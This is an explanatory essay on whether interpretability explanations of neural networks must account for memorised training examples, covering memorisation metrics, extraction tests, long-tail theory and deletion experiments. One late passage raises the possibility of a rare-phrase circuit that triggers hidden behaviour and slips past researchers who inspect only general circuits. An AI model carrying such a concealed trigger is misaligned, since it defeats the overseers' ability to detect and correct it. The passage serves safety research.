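# Must Explanations of Neural Networks Cover Memorised Training Examples?

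## What is a memorised training example, and what does it mean to explain a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the internal parts of a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Neural networks learn general patterns, such as the grammar of a language, from their training examples, and they also store some of the individual examples. Researchers disagree about how much of a network an explanation should account for, and about whether it has to describe the stored examples.

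### Parameters and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts from random values. A program runs the network on examples, scores the outputs with a single number, the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

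Networks that classify images or predict text are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, written $-\log p_y$ by Becker, Konrad and colleagues in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Suppose a network reads three handwritten digits and gives the labels on file probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 3.00 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the average is 1.11. Nearly all of that comes from the third image. Perhaps it is a 7 that somebody labelled as a 1, since the "correct" answer is just the label on file. If more training then raises the 0.05 to 0.95 without changing the other two probabilities, the average loss drops to 0.13, although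 the network has become no better at reading digits.

Language models work the same way, with the next token (a word or a piece of one) in place of the label. Their loss is the average surprise per token.

Because a network can lower its loss like this, researchers keep some examples out of training. The loss on the examples used for training is the training loss, and the loss on the held-back test set is the test loss. In one of Becker and colleagues' runs, an image classifier learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy on the training and test photographs began to diverge after about 20 passes through the data. It finished near 93% on the first and about 67% on the second. They also gave each photograph a meaningless random label and attached a small extra layer that tried to predict it from the network's internal state. By the end the layer got about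 70% of these labels right. No general knowledge of what photographs show could help with that, so the network's internal state must still have distinguished individual photographs from one another. (The same layer failed when they attached it to an untrained network, which makes it unlikely that the layer was doing the work alone.)

A gap between training and test results is a sign that something like memorisation has happened. It doesn't identify the examples.

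### Memorisation as a comparison between models

To find out whether a network memorised a particular example, one can ask how well it would have done on that example without ever training on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, score an image this way: the probability that a model gets its label right after training with the image, minus the same probability after training without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues extended the idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For a training document $x$,

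$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ measures how well a model does on $x$. Zhang and colleagues set $M$ to the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. An example is memorised if its score is large.

Measuring this by leaving out one example at a time is impractical. Feldman and Zhang estimate that a dataset of 50,000 images would require millions of training runs, since each comparison needs many repeats to average out the randomness of training. Researchers can instead train models on random subsets of the data. Each example is in some subsets and not in others, so a single batch of models gives scores for all the examples. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents,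 so roughly 100 models saw any given document and 300 did not. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, trains only two models on complementary halves of the data and compares them, which gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy for any single example.

In a collection of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found that a report written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models not trained on it. A notice about stock options, one of many near-identical notices, scored 0.04. Most articles scored closer to the notice, and 85% never scored above 0.2 during training. These figures are a poor guide to how much a current language model memorises, because the models were small and trained for 60 passes over the data. For ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of the training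 images score 0.3 or higher.

A low score can also mean that the example was too hard. Some garbled or foreign-language documents scored low because even the models trained on them could not learn them. The score is also an average over many runs of a training procedure, whereas an interpretability researcher usually has one finished network to explain. A high score makes it likely that this network stores the example, but does not show where.

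Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, list seven definitions of memorisation, including one that counts a token as memorised whenever the model predicts it correctly. They rightly object that this is just accuracy. Under that definition, a model that has learned English grammar would count as having memorised every verb ending it predicts correctly.

### Reproducing a text is weaker evidence

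A popular test for memorisation in language models is to supply the opening of a training document and check whether the model continues it word for word. But a model may also pass this test because the text is easy to guess.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete from their first half, deleted those sequences from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. Every completed sequence they looked up had near-copies that the deletion had missed. When they deleted every passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the model still completed about 1% of the targets, mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once,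 Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on a different model, where many of the completed texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

The test lacks a baseline. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) supply one in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. With Wikipedia passages and ten-token endings, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the passages it was trained on and 1.84% of the unseen ones. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be endings that the model can predict without having memorised them. With 50-token endings the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

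A model can also store text without reproducing it. Cooper and colleagues found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages to which Llama 3.1 70B gives a higher probability than to anything comparable in a later book by the same author. The model would be likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts. This comparison and the counterfactual one are both better than counting matches, but Cooper and colleagues compare different texts in the same model, while Zhang and colleagues compare the same text in different models.

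### A mislabelled image, a grammatical rule and a rare quotation

The 7 with the label 1 is the clearest case of memorisation. Nothing in the other images suggests that this one is a 1, and Feldman and Zhang point out that a network can fit such an example only by memorising its label. Its score will be close to 1. Memorising this label also doesn't help the network classify new images. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, put wrong labels on some of the handwritten digits in a standard dataset and tracked the memorised fraction, which is the share of mislabelled digits for which the network outputs the wrong label it was given. As that fraction rose, the network's predictions on the training digits carried more information about the wrong labels, but its predictions on new digits with freshly drawn wrong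 labels carried almost none.

A grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement in English ("the keys to the cabinet *are* missing"), is at the other end. If any one sentence is removed from the training data, the network can still learn the rule from millions of others, so the rule doesn't noticeably raise any single sentence's score. Learning the rule lowers the loss on both training and test text. Networks also tend to learn such rules early because, as the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains, a structure that many examples share gets more frequent and more consistent updates than a quirk of one example.

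The awkward case, from Dmitry Vaintrob's post *Dmitry's Koan*, is a line from some niche work of genre fiction that committed fans have shared online a few dozen times. If you delete one copy from the training data, the model still learns the line from the others, so each copy gets a low score. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in their data, where scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39 among the duplicated documents). But the model would presumably lose the line if you deleted every copy, so it seems perverse to say that the model has not memorised it. The sensible fix is to treat the copies as one example and remove them as a group.

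But the group's size needs a limit. Removing every recipe from the training data would ruin a model's cooking advice, and nobody would call everything it had learned about cooking one memorised example. There is no obvious place to set the limit between the fan quotation and all of cooking. Unlike the mislabelled digit, the quotation will probably also appear in the test data, because a few dozen copies are in circulation. This difference matters for explanations because storing the quotation then lowers the test loss, just as learning the grammatical rule does.

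### What an explanation consists of

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what interpretability methods produce. Some methods identify features. A feature is a structure in the network's internal activity, often a direction in the space of possible activity patterns, that tracks some concept and affects the output when a researcher strengthens or suppresses it. Other methods identify circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out an identifiable piece of its computation. Barez and colleagues draw a circuit as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. In the best-known example, the induction head circuit, two of a language model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) work together to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.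 A third kind of method splits the weights themselves into pieces that each perform some part of the computation.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts. The label of a single mislabelled digit is hardly reusable, so a search for features in this sense may miss whatever the network uses to store it. Their definition of a circuit doesn't require reusability, so it includes memorisation circuits, which are parts of the network that improve the output on only one or a few training examples.

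Researchers test a proposed explanation by interfering with the network. In an ablation, they remove a part, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measure how much the loss rises. If the part does what the explanation claims, performance should fall on the relevant inputs and stay about the same elsewhere. They can also replace the part with an idealised version, or remove everything outside the circuit, and see whether the network still performs. Neither test is conclusive. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism can pass as a genuine cause of some behaviour while other mechanisms that contribute to it go unnoticed.

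The choice of inputs matters at least as much. By the usual standard, a circuit for some capability succeeds if it recovers the network's performance on a dataset that exercises that capability. A circuit for subject-verb agreement could score perfectly on a dataset of ordinary sentences while leaving out everything the network has stored about the fan quotation, because no sentence in the dataset requires that information. This omission is not a fault in an explanation of verb agreement, but it may be one if somebody claims to have explained the network.

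One natural standard for explaining a network is to explain everything in it that lowers the loss. Researchers then don't have to decide in advance which behaviour is interesting, and they can check each part by ablating it. But this standard also covers the mislabelled digit. In a training set of a million images, raising the probability of that one label from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers the average loss by only about 0.000003 nats, yet the circuit responsible would still need explaining, along with the circuits for every other memorised example. Vaintrob regards this as a reason to reject the standard. A standard that counted only what lowers the test loss would leave out the digit but still cover the quotation.

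So whether an explanation must describe memorised examples at all is a separate question from how much coverage to require. Answering the second means specifying what the coverage is a share of. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggests that if one destroyed 95% of the circuits in GPT-4, the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. This is a guess, and nobody has counted GPT-4's circuits to check it. If it is even approximately correct, an explanation could match most of a large model's outputs while leaving out nearly everything the model has learned.

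## Why would an explanation have to include memorised examples?

Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan*, a post from January 2025, that an explanation doesn't have to include memorised examples. The koan of the title holds that a neural network can be interpreted only at some scale of precision. Few researchers would dispute this in the abstract, but choosing the scale is difficult, and the case against covering memorised examples comes out of several failed attempts to choose one.

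### Too coarse and too fine

An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of which tokens followed the previous two or three in a large body of text. Anyone can build one on a personal computer without a neural network. Vaintrob points out that n-grams of up to three or four tokens account for most of the gap in loss between an untrained network and a large model from Llama, Meta's family of language models. The share of this gap that stays closed when an explanation replaces the model is usually called loss recovered, and by that measure a table of token counts would explain most of the Llama model.

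The score is high because the baseline, an untrained network, is so bad. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a network gives every token roughly equal probability, so its loss is about ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. Suppose the n-gram model gets this down to 4 nats and the large model gets it down to 2. The n-gram model then achieves 77% of the large model's reduction in loss (6.8 of 8.8 nats), much of it just by learning which tokens are common. But it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 2%, against 14% for the large model, and the remaining 23% includes most of the improvement that comes from recalling facts, following plots or doing arithmetic. Vaintrob notes that an n-gram model has a higher loss than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and even than much smaller networks. An explanation of Llama is inadequate if it leaves out everything that makes Llama better than a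 far weaker model.

At the other extreme, one could demand that an explanation account for the exact value of every weight. Suppose a network carries out an algorithm that requires a weight of 0.5, and training left the weight at 0.4987. A good explanation describes the algorithm and shows that the actual weights are close enough to carry it out. Explaining the missing 0.0013 would mean retracing the whole training run, and would add nothing to our understanding of what the network computes. Vaintrob is suspicious of any explanation that makes no allowance for error, because trained networks are always imprecise.

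### Where the imprecision comes from

One of the four sources of imprecision Vaintrob lists is noise in the data. A photograph of a cat has pixellation and dirt on the fur, labels can be wrong, and a writer's choice of words may depend on a mosquito bite that reminded them of an old hiking trip. Another source is the finite sample. Even all the cat pictures in existence are too few to determine every detail of what cats look like, so a classifier depends on which pictures happened to be in its training set. The result of training also depends on the random starting weights, how examples are grouped into batches and the size of each adjustment to the weights.

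Finally, a network can often only approximate the function that best describes it. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network built from these units computes a function made of straight segments, so it can match a sine curve closely but never exactly, however much data it is trained on.

Vaintrob complains that theoretical papers sometimes model one of these sources carefully and leave out the others. Vaintrob's example is singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks, in which Sumio Watanabe derived an elegant estimate of the error due to finite samples. Some papers treat this error as the only one that matters.

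Memorised examples only partly fit this list. The 7 labelled 1 is in the training set because of a labelling error and chance in sampling, so storing it is in a sense another accident. But storing it lowers the network's loss, whereas having a weight of 0.4987 instead of 0.5 has no benefit.

### Explaining whatever lowers the loss

The standard of explaining whatever lowers the loss relies on that difference. Vaintrob applies the standard to an idealised version of each behaviour. An explanation can then omit rounding errors, because the idealised algorithm does just as well without them, but it must include memorisation circuits, because a cleaned-up circuit for the 7 would lower the loss at least as much as the messy original.

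Vaintrob expects networks to have room for a great many memorised examples. Trained networks seem to need only a fraction of their parameters to generalise. One can change the weights along many directions (combinations of weights) with little effect on performance, especially on new examples. Vaintrob treats these directions as spare memory, and cites theory and experiments in which each can store about one training example, up to a constant factor. By this estimate, a typical network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, needs at most 10% of its parameters to generalise. If it has 20,000 parameters, the other 18,000 could store up to 18,000 of the 60,000 training images.

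An explanation would then have to show, for each stored image, which parameters hold it, how they work, and why they don't conflict with the circuits that recognise digits in general. Vaintrob calls this a massive headache, and concludes that any useful method must be allowed to ignore behaviours that apply to only one or two examples.

The premise about spare parameters concerns what is possible, and Vaintrob concedes that it may not happen in practice, because training usually stops early. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples networks can actually fit. They trained a network on a small random sample until it classified every example correctly, then started from scratch with a larger sample, and continued until the network failed even after three more attempts. They also checked that each run had reached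 a minimum of the loss, to rule out too little training as the cause of a failure.

The networks usually fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, and fewer still when the labels were random. Random labels are the relevant case here because a network can fit them only by memorising. (Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, could fit more images than they had parameters, but only with the real labels.) So one example per parameter is too high an estimate for ordinary training. But capacity did grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which is enough for Vaintrob's estimate because it is "give or take a constant factor". The evidence is somewhat indirect, because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured a network's whole capacity rather than the capacity left over once it has learned to generalise.

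Language models have much more data per parameter. Vaintrob gives the example of BERT, an early language model with about 100 million parameters and 3 billion words of training text. Even if BERT had stored one word per parameter, it could have memorised only a thirtieth of that text, or 100 million words.

The spare directions are also probably not empty. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that memorised content sits in the flat directions, along which the average loss barely changes. This makes sense because weights that matter for only one example have almost no effect on an average over all of them. A researcher who changes some weights and sees little change in the average loss therefore cannot tell whether those weights are unused or store individual examples.

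The argument does not need the premise. By Feldman and Zhang's estimate, about 400,000 ImageNet images are substantially memorised, but nobody has established that each has its own circuit. If the network stores them all by one shared mechanism, the problem may be much smaller than Vaintrob supposes.

### Explaining whatever lowers the test loss

Under a standard based on test loss, an explanation can leave out the mislabelled 7 but must include the fan quotation. By this standard the circuit for the quotation is as general as any other, but Vaintrob finds it a stretch to put it on the same level as the model's concept of Paris or its grasp of how programmers comment Python code.

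Vaintrob's sequel, *The generalization phase diagram*, gives a better example, French verbs. Most follow regular patterns, but a learner has to memorise the irregular ones individually. In any reasonably large collection of French text, irregular verbs will make up about the same proportion of the training set as of the test set, so we cannot tell by comparing the two losses which conjugations the network derives from a rule and which it has memorised.

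The verbs also complicate Vaintrob's case. Nobody would accept an account of French conjugation that left out *être* and *avoir*, although both are irregular. A network must store them individually, as it must the quotation, and storing either lowers its test loss, but the verbs come up more often. So a standard that keeps the verbs and excludes the quotation needs a threshold, because excluding everything the network memorised would exclude both.

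### A stated degree of generality

Vaintrob reaches roughly this conclusion, that an explanation should aim at a particular point on the spectrum between memorisation and generalisation, cover the behaviours that are at least that general, and describe the rest as a class. One possible measure of a circuit's generality is how likely the network is to make essential use of it when completing a text from outside the training data.

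*The generalization phase diagram* proposes ranking circuits by efficiency, which is roughly how many cases a circuit handles relative to its complexity. In an artificial example, a program reads strings of ten characters, drawn from an alphabet of 100, and must output 1 if the string begins with any prefix on a random list. The list contains one prefix of one character, 100 prefixes of two characters, 10,000 of three, and so on. Prefixes of each length cover 1% of all strings. The program must therefore store one prefix to gain the first percentage point of accuracy, 100 more to gain the next, and 10,000 more to gain the one after that.

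A programmer with limited memory would store the short prefixes and stop at some length, but no particular length separates the rules from the exceptions. The only fixed limit is where a prefix matches about one training string, because storing the prefix as a general rule then has no advantage over memorising the string. In a training set of a million strings, prefixes reach that limit at three characters, on average.

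"Generality" can also mean either how varied the inputs are that a circuit applies to or how often the circuit is used. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* puts the circuit that completes "Barack" with "Obama" towards the memorisation end, because it affects only a small cluster of similar inputs. But that circuit must be used far more often than, say, the grammar of a language that rarely appears online, so it is more general by frequency even though the grammar applies to more varied inputs. Anyone who states how general a circuit is has to say which meaning they intend.

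Vaintrob admits that generality is very hard to gauge, and that it is even harder to verify that one has found every circuit at a given level. The fallback is to state how precisely an explanation accounts for the test loss. Test loss then serves to set a cut-off, where the rejected standard included anything that lowered it at all. (Vaintrob also proposes ways to choose the cut-off and to strip a network down to it, which come up later.)

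### Hard to explain or not worth explaining

The argument so far shows that explaining every memorised example would take an enormous amount of work, but not that the examples need no explanation. Whether they need one depends on what the explanation is for. The amount of work could change with the researchers' tools, and an algorithm might one day do what would be too laborious for a person.

Vaintrob also tolerates gaps for a more general reason: partial understanding is often useful. From 1900 to 1925, physicists worked with a version of quantum theory that everyone admitted did not really make sense, and it led them to a better one. This is a good reply to the view that incomplete explanations are worthless. But those physicists knew their theory was defective, and an interpretability researcher who leaves out the memorised examples should likewise not claim to have explained the whole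 network.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team offers a reason unrelated to labour, which is that memorisation may have no meaningful intermediate steps to explain. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup down to five layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not work out how those layers performed it. They then asked whether the lookup had such steps at all. Circuit explanations break a computation into meaningful steps, as when an image classifier detects edges on the way to detecting a cat. Edges are useful because many images share them. In pure memorisation no shared feature helps. Knowing LeBron James's team, for example, doesn't help predict Donovan Mitchell's. The network may detect that an athlete's first name is George, but that doesn't determine the sport.

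When a network memorises which sport each athlete plays, its intermediate steps are arbitrary mixtures of individual cases. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for other athletes, and the network adds up the outputs of thousands of such neurons so that the correct sport gets the highest score. According to Google DeepMind, the only interpretation available is the full table of athletes and sports.

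If this is right, taking memorised facts apart in search of more structure is pointless. But an explanation that omits the table itself still misses something the network can do. The argument applies only to pure memorisation, and real cases are often mixed. English plurals mostly take an "s", with exceptions such as "children", and even an athlete's surname gives some hint of their sport. The team also allows for other kinds of explanation, such as tracing an answer back to the training examples that produced it, or finding structure in the way the neurons combine.

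### Describing memorised examples as a class

Vaintrob would replace the table with a summary. In *Dmitry's Koan*, the quotation comes from Jane Austen-inspired fan fiction about humanoid cat pirates, and an ideal explanation would note that such quotations exist and that some less important parts of the network store them. This summary could explain the memorised passages or simply leave them out, depending on how much it specifies.

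Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the philosophy of science to define a valid mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. The claim that a network stores some fan fiction somewhere doesn't qualify, because it identifies no part of the network and no causal chain. Suppose instead that a researcher identifies certain weights, shows that a few words of a stored passage activate them, and shows how they then raise the probability of the next word. This explanation predicts that removing those weights will stop the network from producing the quotations but leave its grammar intact, which anyone can test. It explains how the network produces quotations, but it doesn't list any of them.

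Listing every memorised example would add relatively little to an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, and they compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. A list of unrelated quotations has few regularities to exploit, though it would still be the only way to predict how the network completes a particular passage. A good description of memorised examples as a class should therefore explain how the network stores them and state that it omits their contents. Such a description may be hard to produce, since Google DeepMind's team could not find the mechanism a model used to recall facts about 1,500 athletes.

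### The case for covering everything the network learned

The opposite rule is that anything a network has learned is part of what it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has a well-developed version of this rule. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for researchers to practise on, an explanation of a model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on the same networks, Hilton (2026) sets the practical target of estimating the loss by deduction, without running the model on sample inputs, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. Under this standard, researchers don't have to decide beforehand which circuits are interesting. If memorised examples affect the loss, an estimate that ignores them will be inaccurate.

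Explaining a model completely is difficult even when it has memorised little. Hilton reports that some models with dozens to hundreds of parameters, which do things like find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, can be remarkably hard to interpret fully.

Hilton's target also determines how precise an estimate must be. If the loss varies by about 1 nat from one image to the next, detecting the 0.000003-nat effect of the mislabelled 7 would take a sample of around a hundred billion images, so an estimate that only has to match sampling can ignore it. But if the network had stored 100,000 of a million training images in the same way, the average training loss would be about 0.3 nats lower, and a few hundred samples would be enough to detect the difference. A class description might therefore satisfy even ARC's rule, as long as it gets the total right.

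ARC also does not plan to give everything equal attention. According to the post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC does not intend to draw a clear line between what needs explaining and what doesn't. A measure of the explanation's quality is supposed to reflect how important each thing is to explain, and an algorithm with limited compute would build the explanation bit by bit. The post describes deciding how to divide that compute as crucial, extremely hard and unsolved.

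Interference is one of two reasons for the strict rule that are better than the loss estimate. A full account would have to show why the memorisation circuits don't conflict with the general ones, which Vaintrob counts as one of its difficulties. But if the two share weights, this is also a question about the general circuits, because an account of subject-verb agreement predicts what the network will do with a new sentence only if nothing else in those weights interferes.

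The other reason is that a circuit's effect on the loss may be a poor guide to its importance. *Returning to ARC* says ARC's explanations are meant to detect and address misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. A circuit that responds to one phrase in a billion has almost no effect on the average loss, whatever it makes the network do. It would also rank low for generality, so under Vaintrob's standard it would be in the same class as the cat pirates. A researcher who had examined only the general circuits would have no evidence that everything else in that class was equally harmless.

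## Does good performance on new inputs depend on memorising?

Memorised examples may also matter because storing them can help a network with inputs it has never seen. An explanation that leaves them out would then miss part of why the network performs well. Storing the 7 labelled 1 helps with no other image, but the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has shown that, for some kinds of data, storing single examples is the best a learner can do.

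### Groups that appear only once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class of data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, divide into species, and then into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds against the sky. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Any realistic training set will contain exactly one example from some groups. The learner doesn't know how common each group is, and often can't work out a rare group's label from the other groups. If it has seen one photograph of a nightjar, it must either memorise that photograph's label or guess the label of the next nightjar it sees.

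In the simplest version of the model, each group is a single point with one correct label. The learner sees $n$ random examples, and each group's frequency $\alpha$ is a random draw from a fixed list, rescaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. A singleton is an example whose group appears once in the training data. Feldman proves that every learning algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\text{err}(A) \;\geq\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

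Here err is the expected error rate on new data, and opt is the lowest rate that any algorithm could achieve. $\tau_1$ is how often, on average, a singleton's group will appear in new data. So each singleton that a learner fails to fit lowers its accuracy by an average of $\tau_1$.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* gives a two-frequency example that makes it easy to compute how much error a model adds by not memorising. Suppose an app must label birds as protected or unprotected after training on 1,000 photographs. Half of all photographs show one of 500 uncommon species, each of which accounts for one photograph in 1,000. The other half show one of 500,000 oddities, such as hybrids and escaped pets, each of which accounts for one in a million. The training set will contain about 684 singletons (photographs that are the only one from their group), of which 184 are uncommon species and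 500 are oddities. On average, a singleton's group makes up 0.00027 of new photographs. If the app guesses the labels for all 684 groups and is wrong half the time, it adds 684 × 0.00027 × ½, or about 9 percentage points, to its error rate. This raises its error rate on new photographs from an achievable 34% to 43%.

For a more realistic long tail, Feldman uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of 15%. This gap nearly disappears if no groups have frequencies around $1/n$, because every singleton then comes from a group so rare that new inputs will hardly ever come from it.

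No two real photographs are identical, so the argument must also assume that a network that fits one photograph tends to give the same label to others from its group. Feldman calls this coupling. It makes the idea of a memorisation circuit less clear, because a circuit that stores the nightjar training image also tends to improve the output on new images of nightjars.

### Why outliers and wrong labels come along

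In the bird example, nearly all the benefit of memorising comes from the 184 uncommon species. Storing the 500 oddities lowers the error rate by only about 0.025 points in total. But a learner that has seen one photograph from each group can't tell an uncommon species from an oddity, so it has to store both. Most of what it memorises is therefore nearly useless, even though memorising is the right policy.

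Models memorise wrong labels for a similar reason. If one label in ten is wrong, the label on a singleton is still right nine times out of ten, which is much better than guessing. Feldman's bound for noisy labels multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by a margin, the probability that its label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Here the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so guessing would lose the app about 7 points, compared with 9 if every label were correct.

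The theory gives a reason to store a wrong label only if the example is odd-looking. If the 7 labelled 1 looks like thousands of other 7s, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong one may do harm. Networks store ordinary mislabelled images anyway. Feldman's explanation is that standard datasets have few wrong labels, mostly on unusual examples, so researchers have tuned their training methods to memorise aggressively.

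An interpretability researcher can tell uncommon species from oddities better than the learner can, because the researcher can collect more data. In another 1,000 photographs, each uncommon species has a 63% chance of appearing, while hardly any of the stored oddities will appear. A standard based on test loss could then exclude most of the oddities, but it would have to include the uncommon species, even though the network saw each only once. The standard therefore covers far more examples seen only once than Vaintrob's quotation suggests.

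### What happens when researchers remove the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by deleting memorised images and retraining. To identify these images, they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore helped more than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was only about 400 of the 50,000 test images.

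Their second test is more convincing because it follows the theory more closely. If a stored singleton helps with its own group, some test images should depend on one particular training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the network had memorised the training image (a score of at least 0.25) and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the images vary little. Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images in these pairs, 1,298 depended on only one training image.

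They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained 100 times. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Some pairs are near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which inflates the result, but more than 80% of the influences were below the level at which such pairs make up the majority.

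On the other hand, about 18,000 CIFAR-100 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, so most of them had no partner in the test set. They may have been useless, or the test set may have been too small to reveal their benefit. With 10,000 test images, a group that makes up one image in 50,000 will usually not appear at all.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the deletion test on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. To measure memorisation without training thousands of models, they estimated how much the probability of an example's correct label would fall if that example had slightly less weight in training. The most memorised reviews were unusual. Positive phrases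 made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, against 23% in negative reviews overall. One of these reviews opened by praising the film's "tremendous promise" before criticising it.

On all three tasks, deleting the most memorised examples lowered performance more than deleting random ones. For the film reviews, deleting the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, and deleting a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The direction of this result supports Feldman, but the difference is only about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. DistilBERT had also learned a lot of English before it was trained on these reviews, so good performance may have required few of them.

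Deleting an example removes everything the network could have learned from it, including anything general. A better test would keep the example in training but stop the network from memorising it. Training with differential privacy comes close, because it limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* cites results in which this kind of training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But it also makes general patterns harder to learn, so preventing memorisation may account for only part of the drop.

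Other evidence suggests that good performance does not depend on memorising. Dziugaite (2025), in *The Dynamics of Memorization in Deep Learning*, describes experiments that scored images by difficulty early in training. Networks did better when the researchers left out a small group of the hardest images, many of which networks memorise. In another experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the images random wrong labels. The network memorised these images too, and removing them improved its results on new images. This second result is compatible with Feldman's theory, because random relabelling puts wrong labels on ordinary images, and the theory gives no reason to memorise those labels. The first result is harder to reconcile with the theory, unless many of the hardest images were outliers or had wrong labels.

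### When a learner cannot avoid memorising

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but language models also store phone numbers and other details that seem irrelevant to predicting language. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that a learner sometimes has to store such details. In one of their problems, each example is a string of $d$ bits that belongs to a group. Strings in the same group have the same bits at a few fixed positions, and their other bits are random. A learner that has seen only one string from a group can't tell which positions are fixed, so it must store most of the string to recognise the next member.

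For $n$ examples of $d$ bits each, they show that any learner with near-optimal accuracy must store a number of bits proportional to $nd$, a constant fraction of the whole training set, even after discounting everything it has learned about the groups. In some of the problems, a far smaller model would do just as well, but a learner needs much more data to find it. In such a case, a short description of the task would not adequately explain the network, because the network also stores many irrelevant bits.

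*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows that a learner needs to memorise less as it sees more examples of a group. In the paper's main problem, the learner must distinguish members of one cluster of points in $d$ dimensions from background noise. With $n$ examples of the cluster, it must store on the order of $d/n$ bits about them, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 dimensions, that is roughly 10,000 bits for one example but only 1,000 for ten. In the string problem, the requirement falls much faster, in proportion to $d/2^{2n}$, so three examples remove most of it. Memorisation is therefore a feature of rare groups and should decrease as they become common.

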